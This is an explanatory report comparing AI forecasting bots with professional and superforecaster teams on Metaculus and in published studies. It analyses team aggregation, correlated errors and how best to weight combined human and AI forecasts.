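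Ten paid professionals answered 99 questions chosen largely at random from those the bots answered. Metaculus recruits these forecasters for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see what the professionals had said. They answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they had less time but access to the latest news.

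Metaculus picks the bot team using only questions that the professionals do not answer, so luck on those questions doesn't help the team against the professionals. In spring 2026 it ranked the bots by their total score on 198 such questions and took the top ten, which is the same procedure as choosing a select crowd of people by their records. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numerical questions.

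The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event 70 percent and the professionals give it 80 percent. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +41. Metaculus averages these scores over all the questions, so zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the professionals did better. An average of −10 is what the bots would get if they always gave the actual outcome about 72 percent when the professionals gave it 80.

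### From a clear human lead to no measurable gap

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season that had a professional team. The summer interval is estimated from the published p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
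| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No |

Metaculus reports a p-value of 0.00001 for the second quarter of 2025, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for the professionals' lead. In spring 2026 the p-value was 0.247. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the professionals were better. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer, and the two-sided figure for spring would be 0.49.

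The improvement of nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The further improvement of one point by the summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The earlier seasons are harder to compare because Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions at the start of 2025 and changed how it picked the bot team.

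The bots and the professionals also came to disagree much less on a typical question. The confidence interval was less than half as wide in spring 2026 as in the second quarter of 2025, and the increase in the number of questions, from 93 to 99, is too small to explain the difference.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. It is compatible with a real lead of about 6 points for either the professionals or the bots. A lead of that size would mean giving the actual outcome a probability of 80 percent when the other side gave it 75. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no clear difference between the best AI systems and its superforecaster median.

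In spring the professionals had the better score on 64 percent of the questions. That can go with a narrow average lead, because the head-to-head score penalizes confident mistakes severely. Suppose the professionals always say 90 percent and the bots 80. The bots lose 12 points each time the event happens and gain 69 each time it doesn't. If such events happen about 85 percent of the time, the teams are level on average, even though the professionals win about 85 percent of the questions.

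The spring results also varied by question type. The bots scored −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Bots also have some advantages on numerical questions that have little to do with foresight. For example, when the answer has to be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, while a person has to draw a smooth curve. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

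### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

In summer 2026 the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Wilson reports that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. A score of −12 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a 71 percent chance when the professionals give it 80 percent. The selected bot team trailed the professionals by about as much in the third quarter of 2024, on different questions.

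The pattern was the same in spring 2026. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four scored best, but the differences among these small teams could be due to chance. Accuracy began to fall when teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots.

This is partly because most of the additional bots were weak. More than a third of the bots in the spring field were Metaculus's own, and only one of those reached the top 20. Many used older models or cheaper settings. In eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, the one that reasoned more always scored higher. The two GPT-5.1 bots scored 11.3 and 4.6 points per question, measured against Metaculus's other bots.

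A bot's accuracy also depends on the software built around its language model. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot with a single prompt came second out of 96. A year later the best simple bot came 18th out of 173, because other developers had built systems that searched more thoroughly and combined several forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that such additions are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Taking the median of all the bots' forecasts gives a simple bot the same weight as one its developer has refined for months.

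The other part of the explanation is that the bots share errors. Eleven of the spring bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and differed only in how they searched for information. If that model misjudges a question, the same mistake may enter the median eleven times. Different developers also chose similar models. Among the outside developers who answered a survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

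Shared error alone cannot make a larger team less accurate, but it can reduce the gain from adding bots so much that adding even slightly weaker ones makes the team less accurate. The next table uses the earlier formula for shared error, with one top bot's squared error set to 1.

| Correlation of errors | Error of ten top bots | Error of 274 equally good bots | How much larger each bot's error can be before the 274 do worse |
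|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.053 | 171% |
| 0.4 | 0.460 | 0.402 | 14% |
| 0.77 | 0.793 | 0.771 | 3% |

If the bots' errors were nearly independent, the larger team would win even if its members' squared errors were more than twice as large as the smaller team's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between language models' errors, and at that level the larger team wins only if its members' squared errors are at most 3 percent larger. Nobody has published the correlation for FutureEval's bots, and the formula assumes simple averages instead of medians, so the table shows only how sensitive the result is to the correlation. Still, the spring field ranged from elaborate systems to single prompts on old models, and its average error was surely more than 14 percent above that of the top ten.

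The other 264 bots' forecasts may still have contained useful information that giving every bot an equal vote discarded. Metaculus suggests choosing bots that complement each other instead of just taking the highest-ranked, since a bot that is excellent in one niche may have a mediocre overall score. The bot nostreambot, which finished 11th in spring, already does something similar within a single system. It includes xAI's model Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate weakly with those of the other models.

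### How better individuals can end up on a level team

Wilson also ranked people and bots individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Even so, the professionals as a team only drew level with the bot team.

The spring scores suggest that the bots gained more than the professionals from being combined. Individual scores in this ranking are peer scores, which compare a forecaster with the average participant on the same question, so the difference between two of them is in roughly the same units as a head-to-head score. The ten professionals averaged 22.6, and the six members of the bot team that made the top 20 averaged 18.0. A typical professional was therefore at least 4 or 5 points ahead of a typical bot on the team, but the two teams were only 1.25 points apart.

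These figures also give a rough score for each team. The leading bot, GreeneiBot2, had a peer score of 20.5. If it was the bot that scored −4.51 alone against the professional team, that team's peer score would be about 25, and the bot team's would be a little under 24. On that assumption, combining forecasts within each team improved on the average professional by 2 to 3 points and on the average bot by about 6. The true gain for the bots was probably larger, because the four team members outside the top 20 had lower total scores.

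One likely reason is that bots make occasional blunders, which have little effect on a median. Bot developers told Metaculus that unusual wording in a question's rules can cause catastrophic misses. Suppose nine bots give an event 80 percent, but the tenth misreads the rules and gives it 5 percent. The team's median is still 80 percent. If the event happens, the tenth bot scores 277 points less than the others on that question, which lowers its average over 99 questions by 2.8 points.

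The professionals had less to gain because they could already read one another's forecasts and arguments. A professional about to make a serious mistake might notice that nine colleagues disagreed. So the professionals' individual scores include some of the benefit of teamwork, while each bot worked alone. The ranking probably overstates how well a professional would do without the others.

Luck also affects individual rankings. The top professional in spring averaged 25.3, with a 95 percent interval of 18.9 to 31.7, which overlaps GreeneiBot2's interval of 14.4 to 26.5. With nearly 200 participants on 99 questions, some will finish well above or below where their skill would place them, so the drop from nine to six professionals in the top ten is weaker evidence of progress by the bots than it seems.

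The team of all 274 bots still almost certainly beat most of its members, as a crowd is traditionally expected to. If the summer professionals were again about 25 points above the average participant, the team was about 13 points above that average. Similarly, on Metaculus's main site, the median forecast of all users has ranked in the top ten in every two-year period since 2016.

### Bots in an open field: the Metaculus Cups

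Metaculus also holds a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete as individuals on about 50 questions, such as who would win Nepal's elections and whether the US would attack Iran. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

In the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, eight days before the autumn Cup opened. De Neufville shows the top five at that point:

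| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel (person) | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (person) | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

These were interim standings, and some questions had yet to resolve. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

A place near the top of a Cup is much weaker evidence than a team result from FutureEval, because it depends on fewer questions and because, with many entrants, some will place high by luck. Partway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes the Cups as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

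Persistence also matters a lot. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots, running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, placed 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3 percent. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that only 54 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too, so everyone who finished above it had also answered that many. The bot beat more than a thousand people mainly by forecasting regularly, and it ranked slightly below the middle of the entrants who did the same.

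More elaborate bots can use the same diligence to make better forecasts. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the best people and the best bots are too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. Part of the evidence on finance is Metaculus's Market Pulse tournament, in which Preseen's bot beat every human entrant. One tournament win is a small sample. The people in these contests also have some help from AI, which de Neufville says top human forecasters already use to find information and supplement their own analysis.

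## Teams that combine human and AI forecasts

By the summer of 2026, the best AI teams and the best human teams were forecasting about equally well, so an organiser might do better by combining them than by choosing one. If two forecasters have the same Brier score, the average of their forecasts scores better than either forecaster alone, unless their forecasts are always identical.

Experiments with combining human and AI forecasts have had mixed results. In one large test, a blend of an AI system's forecasts and market prices was more accurate than either alone, but several other combinations were less accurate than their better member alone. Whether a blend helps depends on how much less accurate the weaker forecaster is and how closely its errors match the stronger one's.

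### When a less accurate forecast still helps

Suppose an AI system's forecasts have an error variance of 0.016, measured against the best attainable probability, and a human group's forecasts have an error variance of 0.024. Their typical errors are then about 12.6 and 15.5 percentage points. If the organiser gives the human forecast a weight of v and the AI forecast the rest, the blend's error variance is

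(1 − v)² × 0.016 + v² × 0.024 + 2v(1 − v) × C

where C is the covariance of the two errors, meaning their correlation multiplied by both typical errors. When v is very small, adding the human forecast changes the error by about 2v(C − 0.016), so it helps only if C is below 0.016. This is the same as requiring the correlation to be lower than the AI's typical error divided by the human group's. Here that ratio is 12.6/15.5, or 0.82.

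| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the AI | Error of the best blend | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.0141 | 0.0149 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.0156 | 0.0169 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.0160 | 0.0188 |

If the errors of the human and AI forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, combining them with the best weights reduces the error from 0.016 for the AI alone to 0.014, even though the human forecast is less accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, the human forecast adds nothing, and an equal average of the two is less accurate than the AI alone. Equal weights improve on the AI only if the correlation is below 0.61.

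An organiser can check the same condition on past questions without knowing the best attainable probability, which nobody can observe. Giving the weaker forecast some weight helps if the average squared gap between the two forecasts is larger than the difference between their Brier scores. In this example the Brier scores differ by 0.008, so the human forecast helps if it typically differs from the AI forecast by more than about 9 percentage points.

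### Showing human forecasts to AI models

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, compared twelve language models with the 925 participants in a Metaculus tournament. They asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, within 48 hours of each question opening. The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20, and the human median had a score of 0.19.

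The difference was far from significant, but the study could only rule out differences larger than about 0.08. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) list small samples among the flaws of the early optimistic research on AI forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a crowd of models had about twice the Brier score of an active prediction market, and argues that a market is harder to beat than a panel of people forecasting at the same time, because traders react to each other and to news.

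The twelve models together were also less accurate than the best single model, GPT-4, which scored 0.15. The models shared a bias toward "yes" that averaging could not remove. Their average forecast was 57 percent, but only 45 percent of the events happened.

In a second study, the researchers showed two of the models the human median and asked them to reconsider.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
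|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model's forecast after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of the first forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2 both improved, but simply averaging their forecasts with the human median did significantly better than letting the models decide how much to move. The human forecasts clearly helped the models, but adding the models' forecasts probably didn't improve on the human median. The arithmetic of squared errors implies that the human median alone would have beaten its average with GPT-4 unless the two typically differed by more than about 28 percentage points, or 40 points for Claude 2.

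### Giving people an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether AI could help people. In November 2023 they asked 991 online participants for six numerical forecasts about the end of December, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Each person was free to consult a randomly assigned chatbot as much as they liked:

- The "good" chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on superforecasters' methods.
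- The "bad" chatbot was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen.
- The control group's chatbot was an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

The table shows errors in units of the control group's standard deviation. The last two columns leave out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power.

| Chatbot | Individual error | Crowd error | Individual error, five questions | Crowd error, five questions |
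|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Bad | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Individual errors were 24 percent lower with the good chatbot than in the control group, and 28 percent lower with the bad one. The bad chatbot's advice seemed to work so well because of the Bitcoin question. Many people gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The bad chatbot's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the correct one. Without that question, errors were 41 percent lower with the good chatbot and 29 percent lower with the bad one, though the researchers decided to leave it out only after seeing the results.

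On the other five questions, the bad chatbot made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error. This may have happened because the chatbot pushed its users' errors in the same direction. When the researchers asked it for its own forecasts, all six were too high. The evidence is tentative, because it comes from five questions and the paper doesn't make clear whether "crowd error" is the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors.

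Weak and strong forecasters gained about equally from the assistants. The researchers had expected weaker forecasters to gain more, as in studies of AI help with writing and customer service. But they measured skill with only a few short questions, and in the control group the "strong" half did not forecast significantly better than the "weak" half. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true difference in gains could be about half the average benefit, so the trial does not settle whether weaker forecasters gain more.

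The study also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so its results measure the benefit of a strong assistant over a weak one, which may differ from the benefit over working alone.

### Blending AI forecasts with market prices

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and forecast independently, and another agent investigates their disagreements. The researchers tested the system on 322 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each.

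The AI system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A blend with 67 percent of the weight on the price and 33 percent on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. These scores imply that the AI and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points, which was enough for the blend to beat the market even though the AI was less accurate.

On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AI system scored 0.075, the market price scored 0.097, and a blend of the two scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. This is only weak evidence that the traders knew nothing useful, because the system's forecast probably already took the price into account. In a separate comparison on these questions, the system scored 0.075 when it saw the market price and 0.085 when it did not.

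In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found no benefit from combining human and AI forecasts. They collected search results for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, mostly about sport and culture, and gave them to four language models without showing the models the market prices. The table shows the scores at the last forecast date.

| Weight on the models | Weight on the market price | Brier score |
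|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.219 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.189 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.179 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.176 |

The models disagreed with the market about as much as Bridgewater's system did, typically by 18 or 19 percentage points. But their Brier score was 0.043 worse than the market's, while that of Bridgewater's system was 0.015 worse. Disagreement of that size can make up for a Brier score gap of only about 0.034, so giving the models even a small weight made the combined forecast slightly worse than the market's.

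The models in *ForecastGym* could not choose their own searches, so a system that can might add more. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine cases where the models did much worse than the market. In the judge's assessment, public information the models had not seen accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as their misreading of the information they had.

A market price is also an imperfect stand-in for a human forecast, since some traders use AI. A more direct test would blend a leading AI system's forecasts with those of a panel of superforecasters. Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. With scores that close, adding the superforecasters' forecasts would improve on the AI alone if the two typically differed by more than about 6 percentage points. The gain would be small, though. If they differed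 by 10 points, an equal blend would score about 0.107.

### When human judgment makes the AI worse

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and AI models to rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking correlated with the results at 0.74. The best of three trained investors reached 0.45, and 346 managers together reached 0.19. Combining the best investor with the best model gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. The researchers call this an "augmentation trap", in which human review worsens a more accurate machine forecast.

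Giving the investor less weight would hardly have helped. If the method of combining forecasts worked roughly like averaging two standardised rankings, the investor's ranking correlated at about 0.58 with the model's, and even the best weights would have produced a result of about 0.74. The investors and models saw the same project summaries, so the investors had no private information to add. With only 30 projects, the difference between 0.67 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

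In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule for yes-or-no decisions in which one person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The rule is then right 80.5 percent of the time and needs an average of 1.4 people, while a majority vote of three people is right 78.4 percent of the time. But if the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the rule is right 84.7 percent of the time, so adding people no longer helps.

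The researchers applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine decisions, two of them about geopolitical events. It beat the three-person vote in all six, and even votes of 15 people, but it always did worse than the machine alone. The second person didn't help because human and machine mistakes were too similar or the machine was too much more accurate than the people. An organisation might still use the rule because it wants a person to approve every decision, but in these data requiring that approval made the decisions less accurate.

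How people use the AI may matter as much as their skill. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which 77 people in Berkeley, California, forecast live Polymarket questions in teams of three. Only some teams had an AI model. Afterward, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
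|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Overall, the people with AI scored about 0.136, barely better than those without it and far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did much better, but people who looked up the Polymarket price could have scored about the same. These nine also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so their method may not explain their accuracy. The group that checked earlier guesses did worse than someone who always answers 50 percent. The pilot had only nine people in each of these groups, so it supports little beyond running a proper trial.

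### A few strong forecasters or many

Adding more people of the same kind can increase a group's benefit only if the group already improves the AI's forecast. Averaging removes each person's random errors, but those errors are unrelated to the AI's errors, so the covariance C stays the same.

The next table combines an AI that has an error variance of 0.016 with different groups of people. It uses the same illustrative values for people as before (an error variance of 0.06 for a superforecaster and 0.09 for an ordinary forecaster, with a correlation of 0.4 within each group).

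| People added | Correlation of each person's errors with the AI's | Error of the best blend |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.0160 |
| 1 superforecaster | 0.3 | 0.0152 |
| 12 superforecasters | 0.3 | 0.0142 |
| Unlimited superforecasters | 0.3 | 0.0139 |
| 400 ordinary forecasters | 0.3 | 0.0153 |
| 400 ordinary forecasters | 0.1 | 0.0127 |

If ordinary people's errors and superforecasters' errors are equally correlated with the AI's, 400 ordinary people improve the AI's forecast about as much as one superforecaster does, and adding more than a dozen superforecasters brings little further benefit. But the ordinary crowd adds more than the superforecasters if its errors are much less correlated with the AI's. That could happen if superforecasters and AI systems both rely on statistics about past events while ordinary people draw on personal experience.

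*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also makes the general point that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an encouraging experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and models beat groups of only people or only models. None of these experiments compared a dozen proven forecasters with hundreds of ordinary ones as partners for the same AI, so the evidence for a small group comes mainly from all-human crowds.

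Cost also favours a small group. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organiser could use AI alone for routine questions and save the human team for those where its forecast is most likely to differ from the AI's.

### Forecasting before or after seeing the AI

People who see the AI's forecast first may correct some of their own mistakes, but they may also copy the AI's mistakes. This can make the combined forecast less accurate even when individual forecasts improve. In the second silicon-crowd study, the simple average was more accurate than the models' own revisions, which supports collecting separate forecasts and combining them with a formula. The assistant trial suggests a similar risk for people, because the bad chatbot improved individual forecasts but apparently made the crowd's forecast less accurate.

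Newer systems may be better at using other forecasts. When Tao and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, the model moved its forecast about halfway to that price and rarely copied it. It is unknown whether this is more accurate than averaging the model's independent forecast with the price.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to forecast before or after seeing the same AI forecast. A sensible default is to record each person's independent forecast, show them the AI's forecast and reasoning, and let them submit a revision. The organiser can then score blends that use the first forecasts against blends that use the revised ones, and keep whichever works better. This takes little extra work and produces the missing evidence.

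Large disagreements can also show where more research is needed. Bridgewater's system scored 0.114 on ForecastBench when it averaged ten separate forecasts. When an AI supervisor judged the ten forecasts and chose a final probability, the score worsened to 0.117. When the supervisor instead searched for facts that would settle disagreements between the forecasts, and changed the average only if it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125. People might do this job well too, but the experiment involved only AI agents.

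### Equal weights or weights based on past accuracy

The experiments support unequal weights when one side is clearly more accurate. In the two market studies, Bridgewater's system should have received about a third of the weight, and the models in *ForecastGym* should have received none.

The weights are hard to estimate precisely, however. Even with 322 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the weight on Bridgewater's system ran from 12 to 47 percent. Developers also replace AI models every few months, so a weight estimated for one model may be out of date before enough questions resolve to improve the estimate.

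The weights don't need to be exact. In the example with error variances of 0.016 and 0.024 and a correlation of 0.5, any weight on the AI between 39 and 100 percent beats the AI alone. An organiser could start with equal weights if the two sides have similar records, then shift weight toward the side that proves more accurate. If one side is far ahead, it should get most of the weight from the start.

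The evidence for weighting people by their forecasting records comes from all-human contests. In a mixed team, leave-out contribution is probably a better basis for weighting people than individual accuracy, as long as the organiser includes the AI's forecast in the aggregate when calculating it.

### Using people for what the AI does not know

The strongest reason to include people is that they may have information the AI cannot find. An engineer may know that a project is behind schedule, and a local journalist may know that a minister is about to resign. In Manifold's markets about people's own futures, the person concerned often knew more than everyone else combined. Berger and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that combining human and AI forecasts works best when both the AI's digital data and people's experience are useful. The Kickstarter study fits this, since the investors had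 no extra information and added nothing.

But models sometimes have better information than people. In one *ForecastGym* question, review scores for a new release appeared online and the models raised their forecasts sharply, while the market still put the outcome below 50 percent. In another, about an interest rate rise in Norway, the models kept emphasising falling inflation while the market correctly moved toward a rise. An organiser could compare the two sides' past errors by subject to learn where each tends to be more accurate.

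Giving forecasters different material to read may also help. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, AI agents with different evidence revised their forecasts more usefully than agents with the same evidence. That people would benefit too is still an inference from the general value of independent information.

Combining human and AI forecasts cannot correct a mistake that both make. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Averaging two forecasts of 5 percent still gives 5 percent, so an organiser would need to add forecasters who reason differently.

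### Keeping entry open

A closed team of proven forecasters may lose its advantage as people leave or AI systems catch up with their methods. Letting anyone enter gives an organiser a way to find replacements. The evidence for this comes from human crowds. The Good Judgment Project, for example, found its superforecasters among thousands of volunteers.

A team can admit anyone without giving newcomers much influence. Newcomers can forecast publicly, with little or no weight in the aggregate forecast until they have a record. The organiser could score each newcomer on how much they improve the AI's forecast, so that someone who merely copies the AI scores zero. A newcomer who brings a better AI system could still be given weight, since the improvement helps the aggregate forecast whether it comes from the person or the software.

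In Ming's pilot, people with higher cognitive ability forecast more accurately among those working without AI (the correlation between ability and error was about −0.45). Among people working with AI, the correlation was only −0.10. If larger trials confirm this, choosing members of a mixed team by their solo records could select the wrong people, which would be a reason to test newcomers with the AI instead.
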